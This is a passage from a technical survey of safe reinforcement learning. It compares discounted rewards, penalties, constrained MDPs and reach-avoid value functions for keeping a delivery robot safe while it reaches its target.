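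5. Lower p₁ very slightly as well, so that the return from the ramp hardly changes.

The ramp still has the higher return. But the lift eventually opens with probability 1, while the ramp sometimes fails, so queuing is now the only way to maximise the chance of success. Maximising the return from the reward chosen in step 1 therefore leads to the wrong action.

The table gives the returns for a reward of 1 at the bay when the ramp succeeds with probability 0.99.

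| γ | Ramp | Queue, lift opens with probability 0.001 per step | Queue, lift opens with probability 0.0001 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9405 | 0.0177 | 0.0018 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9899 | 0.9090 | 0.4999 |
| 0.99999 | 0.9900 | 0.9901 | 0.9091 |

Raising γ to 0.99999 corrects the ranking for the lift that opens once in 1,000 steps, but not for the one that opens once in 10,000.

Letting the reward depend on the whole history of the run does not help, because the proof never uses the assumption that the reward depends only on the current transition. Accepting a near-optimal policy does not help either, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026).

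Alur and colleagues also let the designer alter the environment, for instance by adding states or a random chance of termination. They prove that even then, if the requirement is to stay safe for ever, no step-by-step translation into discounted reward can guarantee that nearly optimal policies in the altered environment are nearly optimal in the original one. This is because a small change in the transition probabilities changes discounted return only slightly, but it can reduce the chance of staying safe for ever from 1 to 0 if it adds even a tiny fixed risk to every step.

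### Ways round the theorem

The theorem assumes that γ is below 1, that the designer fixes γ before knowing the probabilities, that runs have no deadline, and that the same reward must serve every environment. Each known way around the theorem drops at least one of these assumptions.

A designer who knows something about the environment can choose γ to suit it. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) gives a short proof that the best discounted value approaches the best success probability as γ approaches 1. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows how close to 1 is sufficient. If n steps are enough to obtain a fraction 1 − ε/2 of the best success probability, any γ with γⁿ ≥ 1 − ε/2 keeps the best discounted value within a fraction ε of that probability. With n = 30 and ε = 0.02, this condition requires γ to be at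 least 0.99967. The effective horizon is then about 3,000 steps, a hundred times n, and value iteration needs about 13,700 updates to reduce an error from 100 to 1, compared with 460 at γ = 0.99.

Finding n is difficult without knowing the dynamics. Alur and colleagues review translations of more general goals that are correct for every sufficiently large γ, but how large γ must be depends on the unknown transition probabilities, so in practice designers pick a large default and hope that it is enough. Palasamudram and colleagues describe an earlier method that instead solves a sequence of discounted problems with γ rising towards 1. It converges to the best policy in the limit, but its analysis does not show when the policy becomes optimal.

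The counterexample no longer applies if the goal has a deadline. If the robot has to arrive within 1,000 steps, waiting for the lift that opens once in 1,000 steps succeeds with probability 0.63, and the ramp is the better choice. Hoshino and Nakahira's method adds the remaining time to the state and gives a reward of 1 if the robot is in the target when time runs out, and 0 otherwise. A robot that enters the target or the unsafe set stays there, so it still receives the reward if it arrives early but not if it crashes. With γ = 1, the expected sum of rewards equals the reach-avoid probability for this goal, without discounting or unlimited time. Hoshino and Nakahira applied the method to a drifting car with eight state variables, including the time.

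With a deadline of 40 steps, the short route scores 0.90 and the long route scores 0.99, so the long route wins without any tuning. With a deadline of 20 steps, the short route scores 0.90 and the long route scores 0. The designer still has to choose a deadline, but a number of steps is easier to justify to a warehouse manager than a discount factor.

A learner can also drop the discount without setting a deadline. Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, prove that ordinary Q-learning with γ = 1 converges to the true success probabilities in a finite environment, as long as every run eventually ends whatever the agent does. The limit on expected run length makes the errors shrink, as a discount factor normally would. Let D(s) be the largest expected number of remaining steps from state s under any policy. After one step, the expected number remaining is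 at most D(s) − 1. If the error in each state is at most c × D(s) for some number c, an update reduces this limit to c × (D(s) − 1). Each update therefore multiplies the limit by at most 1 − 1/D_max, where D_max is the largest D(s). If D_max is 100, this factor is 0.99, the same as for discounting with γ = 0.99. On a standard set of verification benchmarks, a version that replays each run backwards reached the optimal value every time, with orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best previous method.

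If a robot can park indefinitely, it can violate the condition that the run must end. Chang and Bansal point out that merging every region where the agent can stay for ever into a single state restores this condition, but this requires finding those regions first. Without this step, waiting can seem as good as moving towards the goal, as it did in the aisle beside the stairwell. *Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (2026) gives a two-state example.

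Average reward is another way to avoid the problem. Alur and colleagues give a reward of 1 at every step after the first visit to the target and average the rewards over an endless run. The average is 1 if the robot reaches the target and 0 if it never does, however long the journey takes, so the expected average equals the success probability. But small errors in the estimated transition probabilities can cause a large loss, as they can for safety.

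### When a large enough penalty is safe

Massiani and colleagues restrict the environment instead. They assume that each action has only one possible result, and they require the system to stay out of the unsafe set forever. They call the states in the safe set viable. From any other state failure is unavoidable, though it may come later, as with a robot moving too fast to stop before the stairwell.

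They assume that a doomed system fails within N steps at most. Under that assumption they prove that a finite threshold F⋆ exists such that, for every penalty above it, all the best policies stay safe from every viable state and earn as much as any safe policy can. In discrete time, the threshold is

F⋆ = [ R_doomed × (1 − γ^(N+1))/(1 − γ) + (R_leave − R_stay)/γ − V_min ] / γ^N

R_doomed is the highest reward available in a doomed state. R_leave is the highest reward for an action that does not lead to a viable state, and R_stay is the lowest reward for one that does. V_min is the lowest return of the best safe policy from any viable state. The bracketed term is an upper bound on how much an agent could gain by giving up safety, and dividing by γ^N offsets the discount on a penalty that may come N steps later.

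That division can make the threshold very large. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, V_min is 0 and γ = 0.95, a system that fails within 10 steps needs a penalty of about 16, but one that can delay failure for 100 steps needs about 3,500. Raising γ to 0.99 reduces the second figure to about 180. Penalising the earliest sign that failure has become unavoidable, such as excessive speed near the stairwell, and not just the fall, therefore helps.

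The task reward also matters. Massiani and colleagues used γ = 0.6 to compute penalties for a simplified satellite that has to hold its distance from a planet without crashing or drifting out of radio range.

| Reward | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 at the desired position with zero speed, 0 elsewhere | any above 0 |
| 1 anywhere near the desired position, at any speed | 111 |
| −1 for high speed, plus a cost for using the thruster | 136 |

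A satellite that passes through the desired position at high speed may collect the reward even though it can no longer avoid failure, so the second version needs a penalty of 111. In the third version, some safe states have such low values that failing soon appears better than a long recovery with low rewards.

In these systems a larger penalty never changes the best policy, but in the two-route example a penalty above 46 keeps the robot at home. The difference comes from randomness. A deterministic robot that follows a safe route never incurs the penalty, so the size of the penalty does not matter. If every route carries some risk, each one reduces the robot's expected reward by part of the penalty. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to do harm if noise leaves no policy certain to be safe.

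Penalties are also unsuitable if the designer is willing to accept a small risk. In one example, an agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or collect a reward of 1 and fail on the next step. With γ = 0.1 and a limit of 0.01 on the discounted risk, the best policy is to take the reward with probability 0.1. If a penalty for failure replaces the limit, the best policy is always to take the reward when the penalty is below 10 and never to take it when the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability gives the same expected return, so maximising the return does not single out 0.1.

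In continuous time with smooth dynamics, a state just past the point of no return can take arbitrarily long to fail, so no limit N exists and the theorem does not apply directly. The theorem also assumes exact values, but a neural network that lowers its estimate for a state where failure is unavoidable may also lower it for safe states nearby. Very large penalties can make training unstable and discourage exploration. Even so, Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which penalty methods outperformed algorithms designed for constrained problems and found useful policies that met their constraints.

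### Summed cost against a reach-avoid objective

Hsu and colleagues compared a tuned sum of costs with an objective built directly from the margins ℓ and h. Their test system is a point that moves upwards at constant speed and can only steer left, right or straight on. It must enter a target box without touching any of three obstacles or leaving a rectangle. In the sum, each step into the target has cost −1, each step into the unsafe set has cost ρ, and every other step has cost 0. They trained the same kind of Q-network for both objectives, with 400,000 updates and 50 independent runs, and measured success over 1,281 starting states.

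With ρ = 0.1, training on the summed cost was slow and gave a poor estimate of where the point could succeed. With ρ = 1, the estimate was reasonable, but the paths often passed close to the obstacles, and the final success rate was still below that of the reach-avoid objective. The reach-avoid paths stayed farther from the obstacles because the margins measure how near a path comes to failure, not only whether it fails.

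Part of the trouble with ρ = 0.1 is that it can make cutting through an obstacle the better policy. These runs ended only at the outer boundary, so the point could pass through an obstacle and carry on to the target. At γ = 0.95, the penalty for one step inside an obstacle is smaller than the discounted reward for one step in the target, as long as the target is no more than 44 steps further on. With ρ = 1, one step in the target no longer outweighs one step in an obstacle, although several steps in the target still can.

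A second test used two thin obstacles, which the point can cross in very few steps. With the summed cost, the point behaved correctly only near the target. Ending the run at a collision helped, especially at the sides, but the point still ran into the obstacles from the central region behind them. The reach-avoid objective gave the right outcome almost everywhere except near the upper edge of the reach-avoid set. Hsu and colleagues suggest that the value changes so abruptly at the top of an obstacle that the negative cost for entering the target hardly spreads to the region below it. The motion is deterministic, so if a collision ends the run, an exact solution of the summed problem would steer round the obstacles wherever possible. The remaining crashes therefore come from the training, not the cost itself.

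The comparison does not isolate the effect of the objective, because the summed cost used γ = 0.95 and the reach-avoid objective used γ = 0.9999. An event 50 steps ahead keeps 8 per cent of its weight at 0.95 and 99.5 per cent at 0.9999, so a network has much less to learn from in the summed version. Hsu and colleagues report no summed run at 0.9999, which might have closed some of the gap or failed to converge. They found that starting with γ as high as 0.99 made learning extremely slow, and in several other experiments they raised it gradually from 0.8.

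The discount factor γ also has a different role in each version, changing how much an arrival is worth in the summed version and how the update mixes the current margins with the next state's value in the reach-avoid version. Hsu and colleagues prove that an exact solution to the reach-avoid version never counts a failing state as a success, for any γ. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) gives a stronger result for the task of reaching a target, with a discounted value function whose sign marks the reachable set exactly.

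## Maximising reward under a limit on expected cost or on the chance of failure

In the two-route example, the designer had to find a penalty large enough to keep the robot off the stairwell route but small enough that the robot would still leave its charger. In a constrained MDP, the designer instead states how much failure is acceptable, and the learning algorithm searches for the penalty that keeps the robot within that limit.

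If C^π is the expected discounted sum of the costs c(s, a) under a policy π, and d is the limit, the problem is

maximise V^π over π, subject to C^π ≤ d

A robot can have several costs, such as collisions and battery wear, each with its own limit.

### Searching for the right penalty

The standard method combines return and cost in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = V^π − λ (C^π − d)

The multiplier λ is never negative and sets how much each unit of cost lowers L. Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then picks the λ that minimises L. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can make L arbitrarily low by raising λ. If the policy respects the limit, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which makes L equal to V^π. The policy that achieves the highest L against this opponent is therefore the best one within the limit.

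Learning algorithms reverse the order and set the price before choosing the policy. Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos (2025), in *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints*, cite a 2019 proof that the order does not change the value of the solution. The reversal is useful because a fixed λ turns the problem into an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc. The algorithm repeats three steps:

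1. Find the policy with the highest return for the reward r − λc.
2. Estimate the cost C^π of that policy.
3. Replace λ with λ + η(C^π − d), or with 0 if the result is negative.

Suppose a crash on either route has a cost of 1, undiscounted for now, and the limit d is 0.05. At γ = 0.95, the short route has a return of 0.696 and a crash probability of 0.10, and the long route has a return of 0.212 and a crash probability of 0.01. The short route scores higher when λ is below (0.696 − 0.212)/(0.10 − 0.01), or about 5.38. With η = 20, λ rises by 1 after each round on the short route and falls by 0.8 after each round on the long one.

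| Round | λ | Best route | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | short | 1.0 |
| 6 | 5.0 | short | 6.0 |
| 7 | 6.0 | long | 5.2 |
| 8 | 5.2 | short | 6.2 |
| 9 | 6.2 | long | 5.4 |
| 10 | 5.4 | long | 4.6 |
| 11 | 4.6 | short | 5.6 |

The robot takes the short route in each of the first six rounds, with twice the permitted chance of a crash. From round 7 the pattern repeats every nine rounds, four of them on the short route, so the policy keeps switching between routes. But the average crash probability over those nine rounds is (4 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01)/9 = 0.05, exactly the permitted limit. The algorithm that Buckley and colleagues analyse therefore returns all the policies it has computed, and the agent picks one at random at the start of each run. If an algorithm kept only its last policy, the route would depend on when it stopped.

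Deep reinforcement learning replaces step 1 with a small improvement to a neural network. In *SGPC* (2026), the agent trains a reward critic, Q_r, and a cost critic, Q_c, and the actor learns to choose actions with a high Q_r − λQ_c. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this turns a standard algorithm into a constrained one with relatively few changes to the code.

### Why the multiplier overshoots

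The multiplier λ rises as long as the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost comes down to the limit, when such a large λ is no longer necessary. The large λ keeps pushing the cost down, and λ then falls until the cost returns to the limit. By then λ is at its lowest, and the cost overshoots upwards. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) shows a training run on a simulated robot in which the cost and λ oscillate like this throughout, with λ a quarter of a cycle behind the cost.

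The two routes give the simplest case. Let x be the probability of taking the short route, and suppose small gradient steps adjust both x and λ. Then x changes in proportion to 0.484 − 0.09λ, and λ changes in proportion to 0.09x − 0.04. These equations have the same form as those for a weight on a frictionless spring, so x oscillates around 0.44 and λ around 5.38 without settling. In the analysis that Stooke and colleagues build on, damping comes from curvature in the objective and the constraint. Here both are linear in x, so nothing damps the oscillation.

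Their remedy comes from control engineering, where the usual multiplier update is known as integral control because it adds up past errors. They set

λ = K_P × (current excess) + K_I × (sum of past excesses) + K_D × (latest rise in cost)

with λ again kept at or above 0. The first term reacts at once and supplies the missing friction. The last raises the price while the cost is still climbing towards the limit. With this change, they reported the best results so far on Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of the disturbances that push the cost around, and treats both earlier updates as special cases of its own. Its tests are also all in simulation.

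Damping does not remove the early violations. Proofs that the method converges to the right policy assume that λ changes more slowly than the policy, so the agent may exceed the limit for many rounds before λ is large enough to change its behaviour. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add that a good starting value for λ is hard to choose and that there is no general guarantee of how fast the method converges.

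### Limiting each update instead

In 2017, Achiam and colleagues introduced constrained policy optimisation, which is designed to stay within the limit at every update. It uses a bound on how much the expected returns of two similar policies can differ. This makes it possible to estimate the cost of a nearby policy fairly well using data from the current one, so the algorithm searches only within a small "trust region" around the current policy and rejects steps that would break the limit. Stooke and colleagues describe the method as nearly satisfying the constraint at every iteration, but slow to find an acceptable step size. In a 2019 comparison on Safety Gym, simple Lagrangian methods performed as well as constrained policy optimisation or better, and they became a standard baseline.

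The idea of restricting each update has since returned in a simpler form. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, write E for the amount by which a policy exceeds its limit and look for the change ξ in the policy's parameters that is closest to the direction of fastest improvement in reward, subject to

α E + ∇E · ξ + (β/2) |ξ|² ≤ 0

where α and β are positive constants. If the policy is over the limit, E is positive and the change has to reduce it. If the policy is under the limit, the change may use up some of the remaining room, but only in proportion to how much is left. The policy therefore approaches the limit ever more slowly instead of overshooting it.

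### How many samples a constraint needs

Under a constraint, a small error in the estimated model can make a permitted route appear forbidden. If the long route's true crash rate is 4.9 per cent and the limit is 5 per cent, a sample may show 5.1 per cent, and a planner that relies on the sample will find no permitted route. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) solves this by searching over all models close to the estimated one, but the number of samples required grows with the square of the number of states.

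Buckley and colleagues obtain a requirement that grows only in proportion to the number of states. For m constraints, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of samples for each pair of state and action is

m / ((1 − γ)³ ε²) if the policy may exceed each limit by ε

m³ / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε² ζ²) if it may not exceed them at all

With either approximate or exact compliance, the return may fall short of the best by ε. The number ζ measures how far inside its limits a policy can stay. If returns can reach 100, with γ = 0.99, one constraint, ε = 1 and ζ = 10, the formulas give a million samples per state-action pair for approximate compliance and 100 million for exact compliance. At ζ = 1, exact compliance needs 10 billion.

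Wei, Li and Yang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, find a similar gap for long-run average reward. When planning, they loosen the limit slightly if small violations are acceptable and tighten it slightly if they are not. Exact compliance again multiplies the number of samples needed by 1/ζ², and they prove that no algorithm that samples every pair equally often can avoid this factor. The learner must also know in advance how long the system can take to settle into its long-run behaviour.

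All these results assume finitely many states and actions and a generative model, which lets the learner sample any state at will, but neither assumption holds for the warehouse robot.

### What a limit on expected cost allows

A limit on expected cost applies to an average over runs, so a single run may exceed it, as *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. An agent can therefore satisfy the limit and still fail in ways that the designer would reject. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) includes a stricter version, in which the discounted cost of a run must stay under the limit with probability 1.

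The average is usually taken over starting states too, so a robot that often crashes when it starts from one charger can still meet the limit if it is safe from the others. Maximising reward encourages the robot to concentrate the permitted risk wherever it adds the most reward. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) instead requires safety from each state separately.

Discounting gives little weight to late failures. If entering the unsafe set ends the run and a crash has cost 1, a crash at step t adds γ^t to the discounted cost. At γ = 0.95, a crash that is sure to happen at step 200 adds about 0.000035. A policy that crashes on every run can therefore meet a limit of 0.05 on expected discounted cost, as long as no crash comes before step 59.

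*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves an equivalence that shows exactly what such a limit controls. The discounted cost is at most δ if and only if

(1 − γ) × [ P₀ + γP₁ + γ²P₂ + … ] ≥ 1 − δ

where P_h is the chance that the robot has stayed safe up to and including step h. The weights (1 − γ)γ^h add up to 1, so the left-hand side is an average of these chances that leans heavily towards early steps. In terms of the random cut-off from the previous section, the limit applies to the chance of crashing before the cut-off.

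Limits on how often something dangerous happens have the same weakness. *Feasible Actor-Critic* converts a rate of one dangerous step in ten, at γ = 0.99, into a discounted limit of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10. The conversion assumes that dangerous steps are spread evenly over the run. In a run of 1,000 steps, the designer would expect at most 100 dangerous ones, but the discounted limit allows only 10 if they all come at the start and 770 if they all come at the end.

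A separate discount factor for cost, closer to 1, reduces the problem. At 0.999, the crash at step 200 counts as 0.82.

### Turning the cost into a probability of failure

Removing the discount from the cost does not by itself give a probability. If the robot falls downstairs and lies there for 40 steps, a cost of 1 per step adds up to 40. Chow and colleagues therefore add a flag to the state, which starts at 1 and changes permanently to 0 after the first unsafe step. They multiply the cost by the flag, so that only the first unsafe step counts. Ending the run at that step has the same effect. The total cost of a run is then 1 if the robot ever enters the unsafe set and 0 if it doesn't, and the expected value of such a quantity is the probability that it equals 1. The constraint becomes

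Pr( the run enters U ) ≤ d

Chow and colleagues assume that every run ends within a known number of steps, so the sum stays finite without a discount. A robot that stops outside the unsafe set still satisfies this constraint, even if it never reaches the target. To require arrival, the designer can also assign a cost of 1 to any run that reaches its time limit outside the target set. The expected cost is then 1 minus the reach-avoid probability, so a limit of 0.05 requires a success probability of at least 0.95.

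If the reward keeps its discount, the best policy depends on time. By step t, discounting has scaled the remaining rewards by γ^t, while a crash still counts in full, so the crash penalty relative to reward is λ/γ^t. With γ = 0.95, this penalty is 13 times as large at step 50 as at the start. The robot should therefore take more care in an aisle entered at step 50 than in the same aisle at step 0, but a policy network that receives only the robot's position cannot learn to do so.

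### Would a user accept a coin toss?

If the required success probability is 0.95 and the robot takes the short route with probability x, the condition is

0.90x + 0.99(1 − x) ≥ 0.95

which allows x to be as high as 0.44. At that value the expected return is 0.428. The only fixed choice that meets the requirement is the long route, with a return of 0.212, so the best policy tosses a weighted coin and earns twice as much.

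Any fixed choice of route either exceeds the permitted risk or leaves some of it unused, but choosing randomly between two routes with the right probability uses it exactly. In a finite discounted problem with a single constraint, randomising once between two fixed policies is always enough. No value of the multiplier λ determines the right probability. At λ = 5.38, both routes and every mixture of them have the same score.

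Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the 0.95 is meant to hold on average over many deliveries or on each one. Over 1,000 deliveries the robot will crash about 50 times, compared with about 10 if it always takes the long route. That satisfies an operator who accepts 50 crashes and cares only about the total. A person standing at the foot of the stairs has less reason to be satisfied, because on about 444 of those deliveries the robot randomly chooses a route with ten times the crash risk when a safer one is open. That random choice would be hard to justify after an accident.

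If a designer wants each delivery to have a success probability of at least 0.95, the constraint must specify that. Requiring this probability from every state the robot passes through rules out the short route, because the probability is only 0.90 once the robot has turned into it. In this example, losing the short route halves the return.

### Reach-avoid probability as an average reward

An undiscounted cost can be used only when runs end. For runs of unlimited length, the average reward from the previous section can express both arrival and safety. Suppose that once the robot enters the target set or the unsafe set, it can never leave that set. Then the expected long-run share of steps in the target set equals the reach-avoid probability, and the expected long-run share of steps outside the unsafe set equals the probability of never entering the unsafe set.

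Ávila and Junca used this idea earlier in *On reachability of Markov chains*. Wagner, Witzman and Ong (2025), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives*, combine it with the average-reward algorithm of Wei and colleagues to bound the number of samples a learner needs. The bound is about B/ε² samples for each state and action, where B bounds the expected time before a run settles into its long-run behaviour. If B is 100 steps and ε is 0.01, this is about a million samples, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result again requires a finite MDP and a generative model.

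Omidi and colleagues use a linear program to solve the same kind of problem for a known finite model. One set of variables gives the long-run share of time the agent spends on each action in each state. Another describes how runs move from the starting states to the states where they settle. The program maximises the share of time spent in the target, subject to a minimum share of time spent outside the unsafe set.

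The solution gives two stationary policies, one for travelling and one for settling. The agent starts with the travelling policy. Whenever it is in a state where the plan calls for some runs to settle, it switches permanently to the settling policy with a certain probability. It needs one bit of memory to record whether it has switched.

A policy can use the time step instead of memory. In the "wait or try" example, the best policy tossed a biased coin once to decide whether to keep trying (probability 0.9) or to wait. A policy that uses only the time has the same chances of success and failure if it tries with probability 0.9 at the start, 0.76 at step 10 and 0.04 at step 50. The probability falls because, under the coin-toss policy, most of the runs still undecided by step 50 are those in which the policy chose to wait.

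In theory, a stationary policy can lose almost everything that a switching policy achieves, but the loss was much smaller in a test with a ship crossing a river in random wind. The ship had to avoid an island and the banks, and could anchor in shallow water. At a required safety of 0.932, the switching policy reached the port with probability 0.160, compared with 0.138 for a stationary policy from the same solution. This was the largest relative difference among the 12 safety levels, and three levels showed no difference. The stationary policy was not necessarily the best stationary policy, so the true advantage of switching may be even smaller.

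| Required chance of hitting nothing | Reaches port | Anchors for good | Hits island or bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.083 | 0.867 | 0.050 |
| 0.85 | 0.401 | 0.449 | 0.150 |
| 0.65 | 0.669 | 0 | 0.331 |

At 95 per cent safety, the ship gives up on the port in 87 per cent of runs. No policy reaches the port with a probability above 0.669, so a requirement of 0.7 would have no solution. These figures come from a grid of positions 0.1 apart, with transition probabilities estimated from 100 samples each. Omidi and colleagues state that their guarantees apply to this finite model and do not automatically extend to the continuous river.

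Both papers maximise one probability while limiting another. If we maximise discounted reward instead, under the same kind of limit and with no deadline, there may be no best policy, as in the scanning loop.

### Robots that give up to save cost

A joint chance constraint limits the probability that anything goes wrong during a whole run of fixed length. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, study a delivery robot that must reach a target within 15 steps with probability at least 0.6 while driving as little as possible. The standard formulation minimises the expected cost of all runs, including the failures. The resulting policy again chooses at random between two plans. On about 40 per cent of runs it makes the robot fail by keeping it near its starting point, which takes almost no driving. On the rest it sends the robot along a long and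 careful route.

Schmid and colleagues argue that this makes no sense if failure is final, as an airline gains nothing from the fuel that a crashed aircraft did not burn. They therefore count only the cost of successful runs. With that change alone, the robot could lower its average cost by crashing whenever a run's cost became high, so their formulation also lets it leave a high-cost success out of the count. Like a crash, a run left out adds nothing to the cost or towards the 0.6, so the robot gains nothing by crashing on purpose.

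They add the cost so far to the state, and add a final action that decides whether the run counts. This turns the problem into a constrained MDP in which, for a given multiplier λ, a run counts if it succeeds at a cost below λ. They prove that the two problems are equivalent for continuous states too, if the costs and transition probabilities vary continuously and some policy meets the requirement.

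The table gives average costs in four simulated environments. The standard policies and the first column of new policies come from dynamic programming on a grid, and the last column comes from reinforcement learning.

| Environment | Standard, failed runs | Standard, successful runs | New, successful runs (grid) | New, successful runs (learned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple obstacle | 0.96 | 16.38 | 16.23 | 15.30 |
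| Obstacle with slit | 0.68 | 16.23 | 14.31 | 16.30 |
| Zigzag | 0.72 | 13.30 | 12.63 | 14.45 |
| Balls | 0.73 | 9.21 | 7.04 | 9.31 |

On the grid, the new formulation lowers the cost of successful deliveries in all four environments, and the remaining failures come from risky manoeuvres rather than from giving up. The learned policies do worse than the standard ones in three of the four environments. In the second environment they never use the slit, probably because training began with a very safe policy and stopped at a local optimum. Learning took between 91 and 132 minutes, while the grid method needed under two minutes for each value of λ. But this robot has only two state variables, and the number of grid cells grows exponentially with the number of variables.

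Schmid and colleagues also bound how much safety a policy from the grid can lose on the continuous system. The loss is at most the product of the number of steps, the rate at which the transition density changes between neighbouring states, the area of the safe region and the diameter of a cell. With the noise and the 0.2 × 0.2 cells of their experiments, this product is in the thousands, and halving the width of the cells only halves it. A bound above 0.6 guarantees nothing, so the evidence that these policies are safe comes from the 1,000 simulated runs of each, not from the theorem.

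Policy-gradient methods can handle a joint chance constraint without a grid. Mestres and colleagues give each run a single score g, which depends on whether the robot stayed in the safe set to the end, and estimate how the policy's parameters θ affect its expected value from

∇E[g] = E[ (g − b) × Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) ]

Here b is a baseline that reduces noise. The formula needs no transition probabilities and works with continuous states. g can be any bounded score for a whole run, so it could also record safe arrival. However, the formula assigns the same blame to every action in a failed run. If one run in 100 fails, a batch of 100 runs contains about one example of what to avoid.

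They used the method to train whole-body movements for a humanoid robot and collision-free flight for a small drone, and both policies worked on the real machines without further training. Their theorem guarantees convergence only to a local optimum, meaning a policy that small changes cannot improve, and they acknowledge that the experiments do not meet all of its assumptions. Pan and colleagues minimise cost subject to a required reach-avoid probability. They also prove convergence only to a local optimum, and it is an optimum of a substitute objective, not of the original one.

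## Learning from which states the goal can be reached safely

If the robot is already moving too fast to stop before the stairwell, no policy can give it a high probability of success. A learning agent therefore has to learn from which states it can still succeed. It can do this by using the margin functions ℓ and h in repeated updates, much like those for discounted return, except that these updates compare numbers instead of adding them. For now, suppose again that every action has only one possible result.

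### The reach-avoid value function

Each step t of a run has a value, which is the larger of ℓ(s_t) and the highest h so far. The run's score is the smallest of these values. Let V(s) now be the lowest score any policy can achieve from s. The robot can reach the bay safely from s if V(s) is negative, but not if it is positive.

Hsu and colleagues derive an equation for V by separating the first step of a run from the rest. Stopping at the first step gives a score of max{ℓ(s), h(s)}. Carrying on gives the score of the remaining run, counted from the next state s′, unless h(s) is higher, because the highest h so far includes the first step. The robot takes the lower of the two:

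V(s) = min{ max{ℓ(s), h(s)}, max{h(s), min over a of V(s′)} }

Since h(s) appears in both parts, we can take it outside:

V(s) = max{ h(s), min{ ℓ(s), min over a of V(s′) } }

The inner minimum compares arriving now with arriving later. The outer maximum then overrides the result if the current state is unsafe. In the stairwell, where h is positive, V is positive no matter what lies beyond it.

Like the equation for the reach-avoid probability, this one can have wrong solutions. Suppose the robot is stuck on a charger where ℓ = 5 and h = −3. The equation there is V = max{−3, min{5, V}}, and every number from −3 to 5 satisfies it. The correct value is 5. If the first guess is −1, updates never change it, and the charger is wrongly counted as a state from which the robot reaches the bay.

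The update is therefore not a contraction. Guesses of −1 and 4 for the charger are still 5 apart after an update. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, make the same point about problems with only one set to reach or avoid, where any constant guess below the lowest value of ℓ solves the equation.

With exact updates, starting from max{ℓ, h} in every state avoids the problem. After k updates, V is the lowest score achievable within k steps, and it falls towards the correct value as k grows. But a neural network makes small errors throughout training, and each error acts as a new starting guess. Akametalu and colleagues also note that an agent still learning the dynamics has to restart from the prescribed guess whenever it revises its model, whereas with a contraction it could continue from its previous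 answer.

### Discounting as a chance of stopping

In 2019, Fisac and colleagues turned the update for safety alone into a contraction by adding a discount factor. Here too, γ acts as the chance that the run continues after each step. If it stops, only the current margin counts. With the signs used here, their equation is

V(s) = (1 − γ) h(s) + γ max{ h(s), min over a of V(s′) }

The equation has exactly one solution because taking a maximum or a minimum cannot widen the gap between two candidate solutions, and multiplying by γ narrows it.

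However, that solution can be too optimistic. If h is −1 now but every action leads to a crash, with h equal to 1 from then on, then V = −(1 − γ) + γ = 2γ − 1, which is negative for any γ below 0.5. The state then counts as safe because the run may stop before the crash.

Hsu and colleagues extended the idea to reach-avoid problems. If the run stops at the current step, its score is max{ℓ(s), h(s)}, so the equation becomes

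V(s) = (1 − γ) max{ ℓ(s), h(s) } + γ max{ h(s), min{ ℓ(s), min over a of V(s′) } }

Stopping early now counts as failure unless the robot is already in the target, so discounting makes V more conservative. Discounting also corrects the wrong guess for V at the charger. At γ = 0.9, a guess of −1 becomes −0.4 after one update and 0.14 after two, and then rises towards 5.

A chain of three states shows how much caution this adds. The last state is in the target, with ℓ = −1. One step before it ℓ is 1, and two steps before it ℓ is 2. Nothing is unsafe, and h is −1 throughout. Without discounting, V is −1 in all three states. With discounting, V is still −1 in the target, and the other two values are

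one step away: V = (1 − γ) × 1 + γ × (−1) = 1 − 2γ

two steps away: V = (1 − γ) × 2 + γ × (1 − 2γ) = 2 − γ − 2γ²

| γ | One step away | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 1.28 |
| 0.6 | −0.20 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | −0.60 | −0.08 |
| 0.9 | −0.80 | −0.52 |
| 0.99 | −0.98 | −0.95 |

The state one step away counts as reachable only if γ exceeds 0.5, and the state two steps away only if γ exceeds about 0.78. Both are in fact reachable, so a small γ makes the set too small.

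Hsu and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The discounted equation is a weighted average of two terms, and the first, max{ℓ, h}, is never smaller than the second, which is lower only when carrying on is better than stopping. A smaller γ puts more weight on the first term, which can only raise V. This can make a reachable state appear unreachable, but not the reverse. The discounted set therefore lies inside the true reach-avoid set for every γ below 1, and it grows as γ rises. It approaches the true set as γ approaches 1, provided the true set has an interior and V isn't flat at zero along its edge.

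However, the set can grow slowly. Suppose the chain continues, with ℓ = n at the state n steps from the target. The table gives the farthest state with a negative V and the number of updates after which the contraction guarantees that an error has shrunk to a hundredth of its original size.

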